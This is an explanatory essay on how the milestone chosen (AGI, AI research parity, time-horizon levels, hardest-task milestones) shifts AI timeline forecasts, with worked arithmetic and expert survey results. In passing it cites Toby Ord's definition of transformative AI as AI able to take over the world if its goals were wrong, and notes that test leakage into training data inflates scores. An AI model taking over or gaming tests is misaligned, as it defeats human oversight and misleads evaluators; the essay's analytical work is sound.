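# How the choice of milestone changes AI timeline forecasts

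## What a timeline forecast predicts

An AI timeline forecast gives a date, or a spread of probabilities over many dates, for a future event in AI development. People use these forecasts to judge how long they have to prepare. Some are for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, while others are for the automation of one field of work or a score on a test. The *target* of a forecast is the event or level whose date is being predicted.

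Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, gives early 2030 as her middle estimate for AI research parity, the point at which removing the AIs would slow AI research more than removing the people. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an early 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives late 2034 for the point at which AI matters as much in mining, manufacturing, construction, hardware research and winning wars. Most of the gap of nearly five years comes from the difference in targets. The essay's date for AI research parity is early 2031, about a year after Cotra's. The two forecasts agree only roughly about how fast AI is improving, since Cotra gives mid 2032 for a similar physical target that leaves out war, more than two years before the essay's date.

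The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg expects "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. He defines minimal AGI as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI can also achieve exceptional feats, such as devising a new scientific theory. Since both dates reflect the same forecaster's view of progress, only the difference in milestones can explain the gap between them.

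Many disagreements about timelines would remain even if everyone forecast the same milestone. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee both discuss AI that can sustain itself without people. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee's middle estimate is 50 years, because he expects anything involving robots and capital equipment to go slowly.

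### The parts of a forecast

To get from a target to a date, a forecaster needs a measure of progress, a level on that measure that she would count as reaching the target, and an assumed path from today's level to that one. In an invented example, the target is AI that can run a software project alone, and the measure is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete. The forecaster decides that tasks of 32 working days would be enough. Today's best model can complete tasks of one working day, and she assumes that this length doubles every four months. Going from 1 to 32 takes five doublings, so her date is twenty months away.

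But she isn't certain that each doubling will take four months. The wait is fifteen months if each doubling takes three months, and forty if each takes eight. She may also doubt that 32 days is the right level. Weighing these possibilities gives her a probability distribution over dates. Her *median date* is the date by which half of the probability has accumulated, and it is usually the only number other people hear.

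METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, runs a similar calculation by computer in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Each run of the model follows one possible path, in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. In most of the 40 sample runs, AI does 99% of AI research and development by the early to mid 2030s.

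The path a forecast assumes deserves as much attention as its target. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, largely argues that computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy can probably all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists several things that might break the trend, including a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and heavy automation of AI research, which would speed up progress. Forecasters also differ in what they leave out. The Redwood forecaster allows for ordinary regulation but mostly ignores any aggressive attempt by governments to slow AI down, and concedes that this may be a mistake.

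A forecast's target has to be clear enough for people to recognise when it has arrived, and AGI often isn't. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball claimed that one existing model, Claude Opus 4.5, was basically AGI or at least met that definition; Cotra, in another issue of Planned Obsolescence, recalls that she and many others pushed back. If people cannot agree whether an event has already happened, a predicted date for it means little. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* deals with this problem by first spelling out what Anthropic's phrase "powerful AI" would have to mean for anyone to check the prediction. It then gives the prediction, under that interpretation, a probability of about 6%.

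Forecasts also differ in where the predicted event takes place. A capability may exist inside one company well before many people use it, and many people may use it well before it affects wages or output. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that computer scientists typically forecast the existence of a capability, while economists forecast its effects on the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

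### Three kinds of target

Some forecasts use a *hardest-task milestone*, which AI reaches only when it can do everything in a stated set, so the date depends on whichever ability comes last. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. Fortune (2026) reports that he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people. He named several that are still missing, including learning continuously and learning from only a few examples, and AI that lacked any one of them would not meet his definition.

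Other forecasters predict when AI will speed up AI research. Cotra's AI research parity is one such milestone, and she expects people will still be better than AI at many important parts of the research when AI reaches it.

A forecaster can also pick a level on a measured trend. For example, the Redwood author predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas.

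AI research parity and a level on a trend are both *capability thresholds*. AI passes such a threshold when its overall ability or usefulness reaches a stated amount, even if it still cannot do some of the tasks. The distinction between capability thresholds and hardest-task milestones is not always sharp. METR's 99% of AI research and development is formally a threshold, but forecasters have to think hard about what the difficult last few per cent consist of.

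### Benchmarks, time horizons and the ECI

A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare AI models. It might consist of mathematics problems, with the share of correct answers as the score. Benchmarks work best for narrow abilities. Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a specific skill is much easier to measure because one can build a test around it, whereas generality requires many different kinds of measurement. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and after that its scores can no longer show progress.

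A *time horizon* measures progress in hours, days or months instead of percentages. It is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. The time the model itself takes is not counted. Redwood Research explains that the 50% mostly reflects differences between tasks, because some are harder for the model than others of the same length, rather than an even chance of success on every task.

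A time horizon also depends on the collection of tasks used to measure it. The Redwood author estimated in early 2026 that the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks requiring little ideation was around twenty times as long as on METR's collection. On tasks drawn at random from the internal work of AI companies, the author estimated that it was shorter than on METR's by a factor of perhaps two or three. Those guesses imply that the same models' horizons on the two kinds of task differ by a factor of forty to sixty. The required success rate matters about as much. Where the author expected a 50% horizon of years to decades, the expected 90% horizon was closer to hours or days.

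The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to combine each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The units are abstract, like those of an IQ scale, but forecasters can convert an ECI score back into the result it implies on a particular benchmark. The index appeals to forecasters because it gives them a longer trend line. A single benchmark is useful only from when models start to score on it until they solve nearly all of it, while the index can continue after models have reached that point on any one of its benchmarks.

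### From a score to a milestone

If AI began to do most of the work of AI research, that milestone would matter in itself, and people might well change their plans because of it. Few would do so merely because a benchmark score had reached some number, since the score matters as evidence about such milestones. A forecaster who extrapolates the score therefore needs a reason to think that a model with a given score would bring about the milestone.

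Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* uses one job to show how far a forecast for tasks can be from a forecast for the whole job. Its author estimated when AI would be able to do some of the job's tasks. One was copying a finished article from Google Docs into two publishing systems. The AI agent that the author tried had serious trouble with the footnotes, and the author gave AI a 10% chance of managing the task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. The author warns readers not to infer from this that the job itself will be gone by early 2029.

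The same gap exists on a larger scale between time horizons and AI research. Even if the Redwood prediction comes true and AI can do years of easily checked programming, the author expects by default only a moderate speed-up of AI research, because much of that research needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to try, and these would soon become the bottleneck. Someone could accept every measured horizon and still reject this argument, because it concerns the link between horizons and the speed of research.

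Google DeepMind builds links of this kind for dangerous abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company defines a threshold at which misuse could occur and maps it to a score on a set of test tasks. The company typically uses the score to argue that a model lacks the ability and needs no safeguards yet. A timeline forecaster has to argue instead that a model with a high enough score has the ability. This is harder to defend, because a model can pass every test task and still fail at parts of the job that the test left out.

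Choosing a target that anyone can verify moves the uncertainty to how that target relates to the event the forecaster cares about, where it is easier to overlook. The philosopher Toby Ord considered such targets in the discussion under his essay *Broad timelines* (2026). Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader objected that people could argue for years over whether such a thing had arrived. Ord agreed that the definition was vague but saw no precise replacement that would tell him by when safety work has to be finished. If he forecast the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, he would also need to forecast how that year relates to the safety deadline. He would also have to account for jobs reserved for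 humans because of legal responsibility, which are irrelevant to the danger. The reader's objection still stands, since nobody can score a forecast if it is never clear that its target has arrived.

### What "50% by 2040" means

A forecast of "50% by 2040" means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to happen by the end of 2040. The other 50% covers all later years and the possibility that the event never happens. The figure is a probability, not a share of tasks or jobs, and it differs from the 50% in a time horizon, which is a success rate.

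A median of 2040 does not make 2040 the expected date in the statistical sense, and 2040 need not be the most likely single year. Koby Lewis, in *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* (2026), points out that anyone who puts some probability on "never" has no finite average date, which is a good reason to quote medians. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI). Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that TED-AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord suspects that most people who hear "2030" will take it as the date after which they can complain that the forecast was wrong, even though Kokotajlo puts half of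 the probability later than that.

Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's can also be misleading. Suppose progress has two consecutive stages, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking 2 years and a 40% chance of taking 10. The median length of each stage is 2 years, but there is only a 36% chance that both are quick, so the median time to finish both is 12 years. The median dates for the two milestones are therefore 10 years apart, even though the median wait between them is 2 years. Real forecasts have a similar but milder long tail of slow outcomes. The Redwood author's medians for AI research parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity arrives before 2035, the author's median for the wait between them is only about 1.75 years.

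## How moving the target moves the date

A forecaster who makes her target harder has to give a later date. How much later depends on the path she assumes AI progress will take. The same change in target can delay the date by three months on one path and a year on another.

### Raising the level on a steady trend

Suppose a measure doubles at regular intervals. The number of doublings between a lower and a higher level is log₂(higher level ÷ lower level). Going from 1 to 32 working days took five doublings in the earlier example, because log₂(32) is 5. The extra wait for the higher level is then:

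delay = doubling time × log₂(higher level ÷ lower level)

How far the date moves depends only on the ratio between the old and new targets. Tripling the target adds log₂(3), or about 1.58, doublings. With a doubling time of four months, that delays the date by 6.3 months, whether the target rises from one hour to three or from one working year to three.

Kokotajlo made this kind of change in 2026, in the opposite direction. He forecasts the date of Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He used to think this would take an 80% time horizon of three years. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the requirement to one year. With his estimated doubling time of four months, the formula shows that this change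 alone would make the date about six months earlier. His median date moved by more than a year, from late 2029 to mid 2028, but he had also shortened his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months and added newly tested models to the data.

The trend does not determine which time horizon a forecaster should require. Kokotajlo argues for a fairly low one, according to a colleague at the AI Futures Project who admits to not fully understanding the argument. He reportedly thinks AI only has to manage tasks long enough to reach "escape velocity", after which its time horizon stays ahead of the tasks it needs to do. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

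Requiring a higher success rate also makes a milestone harder to reach. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, cite METR's finding that a model's 80% time horizon is about a fifth of its 50% time horizon. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so if the time horizon doubles every four months, switching from 50% to 80% while keeping the same number of hours moves the forecast date back by about nine months.

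### Doublings that shrink or lengthen

Doublings need not all take the same time. In their forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, Lifland gave a 45% probability that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and Jurkovic gave 40%. They reasoned that going from one-month to two-month tasks may need less AI progress than going from one hour to two, because the skills for long projects carry over to longer ones. Both gave a 10% probability that each doubling takes 10% more time than the one before.

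Both alternatives have defenders and critics, but the arithmetic is the same whoever is right. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that much of the blogger titotal's well-known critique of AI 2027 was aimed at the shrinking doublings. In support of slower growth, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concludes that the curve's steepest point has already passed.

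Let the first doubling take *d* months and each later one *q* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*d* + *dq* + *dq*² + … + *dqⁿ*⁻¹ = *d*(1 − *qⁿ*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

If the first doubling takes four months, *n* doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months when each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 40 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) months when each is 10% longer. Both formulas also work when *n* is not a whole number.

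For example, if the time horizon is 16 hours today, a forecaster might set the target at 167, 2,000 or 6,000 hours. Lifland and Jurkovic count 2,000 hours as a working year, so these targets are roughly a month, a year and three years of one person's work.

| Target | Doublings needed | Months if each doubling takes 4 months | Months if each takes 10% less than the last | Months if each takes 10% more than the last |
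|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.38 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| 2,000 hours | 6.97 | 27.9 | 20.8 | 37.7 |
| 6,000 hours | 8.55 | 34.2 | 23.8 | 50.4 |

The three paths reach the one-month target within about three months of each other, but their dates for the three-year target are more than two years apart. Tripling the requirement from 2,000 to 6,000 hours delays the date by about 3 months if doubling times shrink, 6 if they stay constant and 13 if they lengthen. The choice of requirement therefore matters more to someone who expects doubling times to lengthen than to someone who expects them to shrink.

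If each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, forecasters can disagree widely about the horizon required and still predict similar dates. Lifland and Jurkovic both forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's central estimate of the required 80% time horizon was 10 working years, 80 times Jurkovic's 1.5 working months. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. That 80-fold difference adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time stays constant, but less than 8 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both got a median of 2027 from this model, although it also let AI speed up its own development, which makes distant levels arrive even sooner.

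### Why the shrinking series runs out at 40 months

However large *n* becomes, 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) stays below 40. The formula therefore puts every time horizon, no matter how long, less than 40 months away. It gives about 30,000 working years by month 36 and about 280 million by month 39. Solving it for the horizon after *t* months gives

horizon = 16 hours × (1 − *t*/40)^(−6.58)

which grows without limit as *t* approaches 40. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the date at which the curve becomes infinite is its singularity.

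The limit comes from assuming that each doubling will always take 10% less time than the one before. Doubling times can also shrink without producing a limit. If successive doublings took 4, 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 months and so on, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about ten months, half the time in the table. But there would be no final date, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. A forecaster who has seen only a few doublings, each shorter than the last, can't tell which kind of series they belong to.

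There are also physical reasons to expect the pattern to break. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses a model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then half a year, and after four years the speed is infinite. Ord shows that a feedback loop made of separate steps can do this only if the time per trip around the loop falls towards zero fast enough. Some trips take seconds, as when AI redesigns the software around a model, but improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that these times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Once they stop falling, growth would settle into a fast exponential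 and later level off.

A minimum doubling time barely changes the dates in the table, but it removes the limit on how long any target can take. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, but never less than two months, the 6,000-hour target moves from 23.8 to 24.0 months and the target of 280 million working years moves from month 39 to month 77. Even people who use the shrinking series have reason to trust it only where it roughly agrees with such alternatives.

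*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population was still finite a month before that date, which shows that a curve can describe the past well and still have a meaningless end date.

### Waiting for the last of many tasks

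The date of a hardest-task milestone is the latest of the dates at which AI can do each task. If AI has probability *F*(*t*) of being able to do each of *N* tasks by time *t*, and the tasks' dates are independent, the probability that it can do all of them by then is *F*(*t*)^*N*. With 1,000 tasks, a 50% chance that AI can do them all requires a 99.93% chance for each task.

Suppose the dates when AI becomes able to do each of 1,000 tasks follow a bell curve centred on the start of 2030, with a standard deviation of three years. AI can do half of the tasks at the start of 2030 and 90% of them by about 2033.8. The expected date of the last task is near 2039.7. A forecaster who requires all of the tasks therefore gives a date almost six years later than one who requires 90% of them, even though they agree on the date for each task.

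The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do the last task (expected date) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent tasks | 2033.8 | 2039.7 |
| 100 tasks | 2033.8 | 2037.5 |
| 10,000 tasks | 2033.8 | 2041.6 |
| 1,000 tasks, correlation of 0.5 between dates | 2032.7 | 2036.9 |
| 1,000 independent tasks, heavier tails | 2032.8 | 2054 |

Adding tasks has no effect on the 90% date, but each tenfold increase in the number of tasks delays the last task's date by about two years. The date of a hardest-task milestone therefore depends partly on how many tasks are on the list. Splitting a job into more tasks doesn't in itself make the job harder, since the new tasks are closely related and their dates are far from independent.

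If the tasks' dates are correlated, the last task comes sooner after the 90% mark. In the example, the wait falls from 5.9 years to 4.2 when half of the variation in each date comes from causes that all tasks share, such as the supply of computing power, and half is particular to the task. The shared causes also make the whole schedule uncertain, since they can move every date a couple of years earlier or later. With independent dates, luck on individual tasks averages out, and a forecaster could predict to within a few months when AI will have mastered half of them. Nobody is that confident, so some correlation is surely realistic. Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed correlation when they estimated how long AI would take to acquire several more abilities it needs for real coding work. In their model AI acquires these abilities one after another, so the delays add up, whereas in a set of tasks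 that AI can learn in parallel only the longest delay counts.

The largest change comes from heavier tails, meaning a higher chance that a date lies very far from the average. The table row uses Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation of three years. More tasks now have dates close to 2030, so AI reaches 90% a year sooner. A handful take much longer, and the average date for the last one is 14 years later. A few extreme cases pull up that average, but even the median is about 2050. Two people could agree on nearly all the progress on ordinary tasks and still be a decade or more apart on when AI will have mastered everything.

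One setting in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 model determines whether AI masters coding tasks more or less all at once or leaves a long tail that only much more capable AI can handle. The project also assumed that this tail eventually ends. It had the curve for the automated share of coding approach a value above 100%, so that the curve passes 100% at some point. If the curve had only approached 100%, people would always have remained better at some important coding tasks, which the project considers unrealistic.

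That decision matters more than it may seem for a hardest-task milestone. Suppose each of 1,000 tasks has an independent 0.1% chance that AI will never master it. The chance that AI eventually masters all of them is only 37%, and because that is below 50%, the milestone has no median date. The date by which AI masters 90% of the tasks barely changes.

### When a threshold speeds up the rest

So far we have assumed that AI cannot affect how soon it learns to do each task. Now suppose that AI makes progress five times faster once it can do 90% of the original 1,000 independent tasks. The date for reaching 90% stays at 2033.8, but the remaining 5.9 years shrink to 1.2. AI can then do the last task by about 2035.0 instead of 2039.7, almost five years earlier.

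Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress, meaning progress from better methods, 8.5 times as fast. Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. Both attributed half of AI progress in 2024 to better methods and half to growing computing power. If computing power kept growing at its old pace, overall progress would be about 4.8 times as fast under Lifland's estimate and 3.3 times under Jurkovic's. Both gave wide ranges, and Lifland's ran from 2.5 to 40 times for algorithmic progress alone.

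The exact size of the speed-up matters less than whether it applies to the whole remaining wait. Doubling the pace saves 2.9 of the 5.9 years, a fivefold speed-up saves 4.7, and a tenfold one saves 5.3. But if half of the wait is something AI cannot speed up, such as a long physical trial, the fivefold speed-up leaves 3.5 years and puts the last task at about 2037.4.

The dates also depend on when the acceleration starts. If it began once AI could do half of the tasks, the 90% date would move earlier, to 2030.8, and the last-task date to 2031.9. Disagreements about acceleration therefore leave a threshold forecast unchanged only if AI reaches the threshold before the acceleration begins. They almost always affect a hardest-task forecast, because its date depends on everything that happens before AI can do the last task.

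### Can a new definition double or triple a forecast?

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". She had earlier defined full automation of AI research and development as the point at which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed, a figure she calls pretty arbitrary. She now replaces that cut-off with three milestones. AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when removing all the people no longer brings the work to a complete stop. Farming is nowhere near this, since every tractor would stand idle without people. AI reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would hurt the work more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when the work would go better without people, as in chess, where a human partner now holds a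 computer back.

For AI research, she expects adequacy in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. If these are two, four and five years away, switching the milestone from adequacy to parity doubles the wait, and switching from adequacy to supremacy multiplies it by 2.5. Her claim fits both of these changes well, but it does not hold for every pair of milestones, because switching from parity to supremacy adds only a quarter to the wait.

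It can hold because a fixed gap is a larger share of a short wait. A two-year gap doubles a two-year forecast but adds only a tenth to a twenty-year one. If the doubling time is constant, the gap between two levels is fixed. In the first table, going from 167 to 2,000 hours adds 14.3 months, which slightly more than doubles the wait, from 13.5 to 27.9 months. Had the forecaster started from a time horizon of one minute, the same change would still have added 14.3 months, but to a wait of 53 months, an increase of 27%. The choice of target therefore accounts for a growing share of the forecast as AI approaches the first target.

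The effect of a harder milestone also depends on whether progress speeds up or slows down. Raising the target from 167 to 6,000 hours roughly doubles the wait if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and more than triples it if each takes 10% longer. In the example with 1,000 tasks, counting from the start of 2027, AI masters 90% of them after 6.8 years and the last one after 12.7, nearly twice as long. With the fivefold speed-up, it masters the last task after 8.0 years, so requiring all the tasks instead of 90% adds about a sixth to the wait.

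This limits Cotra's claim, and her own estimates reflect the limit. Many people have short timelines because they expect AI to speed up AI research, and that speed-up would also shorten the time between the milestones that follow it. Cotra allows only a year between parity and supremacy because she expects AI at parity to do the work of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands working today. The choice of definition matters most when AI would meet at least one definition well before the speed-up begins.

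### The shape of a curve depends on its units

Forecasters often say that AI progress is *compounding*, meaning that gains build on earlier gains, so that a measure doubles in a constant or shrinking time. Whether progress compounds depends on the measure, because the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another.

Ord gives the example of chess computers, whose Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly linearly. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other. On that measure, the same computers have improved exponentially.

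Epoch AI's index, the ECI, raises the same problem. In its August 2026 model, the AI Futures Project treats the ECI as rising by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software. Steady exponential growth in effective compute therefore appears as a straight line, currently rising by 15 points a year. The project also reports that the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise. The same models can therefore show linear progress on the ECI and exponential growth in revenue. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether further exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or something in between.

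Forecasts can go wrong when they refer to *capability* without saying how it is measured. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) infers that AI systems are becoming over three times more capable each year from a seven-month doubling in the length of the tasks they can complete. But it is the length of the tasks that more than triples. If capability were proportional to that length, going from a time horizon of 16 hours to one of 32 would be as large an advance as all the progress from the first computer to the 16-hour model. Someone might defend that view, but the doubling time alone doesn't support it.

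The choice of units can change a forecast because forecasters extend trends by assuming that something stays constant, and a rate that is constant on one scale is usually not constant on another. A model with a time horizon of 2,000 hours still arrives on the same day whether the trend is plotted in hours or their logarithm.

The AI Futures Project's simplest forecast for Automated Coder uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and 20 at Automated Coder. Because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, the forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, which Kokotajlo estimates at five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. In the first five months, uplift would rise from 2 to 3. Suppose another forecaster expects the same initial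 rise but assumes that uplift, without subtracting 1, will keep growing by half every five months. She would expect an uplift of 20 after 28 months. The two forecasters agree about the present, the next five months and the target, but their dates differ by seven months because they assume that different quantities grow at a constant rate.

The units also determine what it would mean for a curve to become infinite. Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line but cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. Other conversions can remove one. Ord considers the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which can become infinite on a particular date simply because the share of correct answers reaches 100%. He thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, so an infinite one would mean perfect reliability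 on tasks of the kind METR tests, however long they are. AI could be that reliable and still be unable to learn continuously or from only a few examples, both of which Hassabis requires for AGI.

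## The case for forecasting the last task

Some forecasters choose the hardest task as their milestone, even though a few difficult tasks can delay it for decades and make it hard to date. They choose it because once AI can do everything, nobody needs human labour except where they want a human specifically, as on a jury. Until then, everyone who wants the work finished depends on somebody to do whatever AI can't.

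Suppose AI does its part of a project instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. If people still do a tenth of the original work, the project runs 10 times as fast, and if they do a hundredth, 100 times as fast. Each task that AI takes over raises this limit on speed, but the limit remains until AI takes over the last one. Similarly, if every product takes 1% of the human labour it used to take, but the economy makes 100 times as many products, there is as much work for people as before. Demand may never grow that much, but only full automation makes workers unnecessary regardless of demand.

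AI researchers expect a long period of partial automation in their own work. Those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) commonly described a stage in which AI makes everyone faster but has to wait for human oversight. One participant expected tools that would make them five times faster at coding. After that, AI would handle parts of the research while people set the direction. Eventually it would run complete research cycles alone, and only then could the field do without its researchers.

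High success rates don't end the dependence either. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI did on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, by 2030 they will complete most text-based tasks at a just-good-enough quality 88% to 97% of the time. If a job consists of 20 such tasks that must all succeed, and failures are independent, AI would complete the whole job 54% of the time at a 97% success rate per task, and 8% of the time at 88%. These figures are too low if AI can notice its own failures and try again, but if it can't, somebody has to find them.

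A milestone that requires AI to do every task is also hard to reach by accident or by gaming. Sarma and colleagues point to evidence that material from widely used tests has leaked into models' training data, which can raise a score without a matching gain in ability. To prepare a model for every task people do, rather than for a known list of tests, a company would have to give it the abilities. A forecaster who uses "every" also doesn't have to defend a cut-off like the 25% loss of speed that Cotra gave up as arbitrary. She still has to decide what "every" covers, and surveys of AI researchers show that this is harder than it seems.

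### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at any of six venues the year before, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The survey team warns that it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues. The results came out in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

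AI Impacts asked each respondent about one of two milestones, chosen at random. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

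Each survey answer paired a year with a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves into one forecast. Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reaches 50%, with sample sizes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

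| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Small differences between published versions of these dates mean little. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, for instance, puts high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 37 years away, or 2059. The choice of summary matters more for full automation of labor (FAOL). In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, the median answer was 100 years, while the combined forecast was about 120.

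The gap has narrowed since 2016, but the waits have shortened too. The wait for FAOL was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2016 and 4.1 times as long in the 2024 survey.

### A gap in the wrong direction

Grace originally meant "task" to be general enough to include a whole occupation. On that reading, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL can't come later than HLMI. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, likewise treat the two questions from 2016 as logically equivalent, and the definition of FAOL uses the word "task" for an occupation. The respondents, who put FAOL long after HLMI, therefore had the two events in the wrong order.

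Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so no one needs to have contradicted themselves. But because respondents were assigned at random, it is very unlikely that the FAOL group contained more sceptics by chance in four surveys in a row. Something about the questions must have produced the difference.

The form of the question can't explain the gap between the forecasts for the two milestones, because AI Impacts used the same two forms for both. It asked some people for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and others for the probability by a given year. This choice changes the HLMI date by about 20 years, although Sarma and colleagues put such framing effects at 10 to 15. The effect shows that many researchers have no settled forecast to report and work one out from whatever the question brings to mind.

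Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group may have been allowing for wars and other disasters. That difference may account for a few years of the 69-year gap between the forecasts, but hardly all of it. In 2023 the HLMI group gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which puts it at about 30% by 2037 on a straight line between them. The FAOL group gave 10% by 2037. If disruption alone explained this, researchers would have to expect it to prevent two out of three of the cases in which AI would otherwise have reached the milestone by 2037. Few people expect that much disruption in the next decade or so, and even Covid didn't set AI back by decades.

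Some respondents may have read "full automation of labour" (FAOL) as a prediction about what employers will do, despite the instruction to consider feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which the survey's wording rules out. (Language models drafted most of their report, so this may be weak evidence of how researchers read the question.) But this misreading could explain the whole gap only if respondents expected employers to go on hiring people for half a century or more after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. Law and custom could protect some jobs for that long, but it's much harder to believe that they would protect every job where a firm could undercut its competitors by switching to machines.

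The remaining possibility is that people picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation". A task sounds short and well specified, perhaps something done at a screen, while an occupation suggests physical work, colleagues, vague responsibilities and things going wrong. If the HLMI group imagined a long list of short, well-specified tasks, its earlier date makes sense, and the two groups were forecasting different events.

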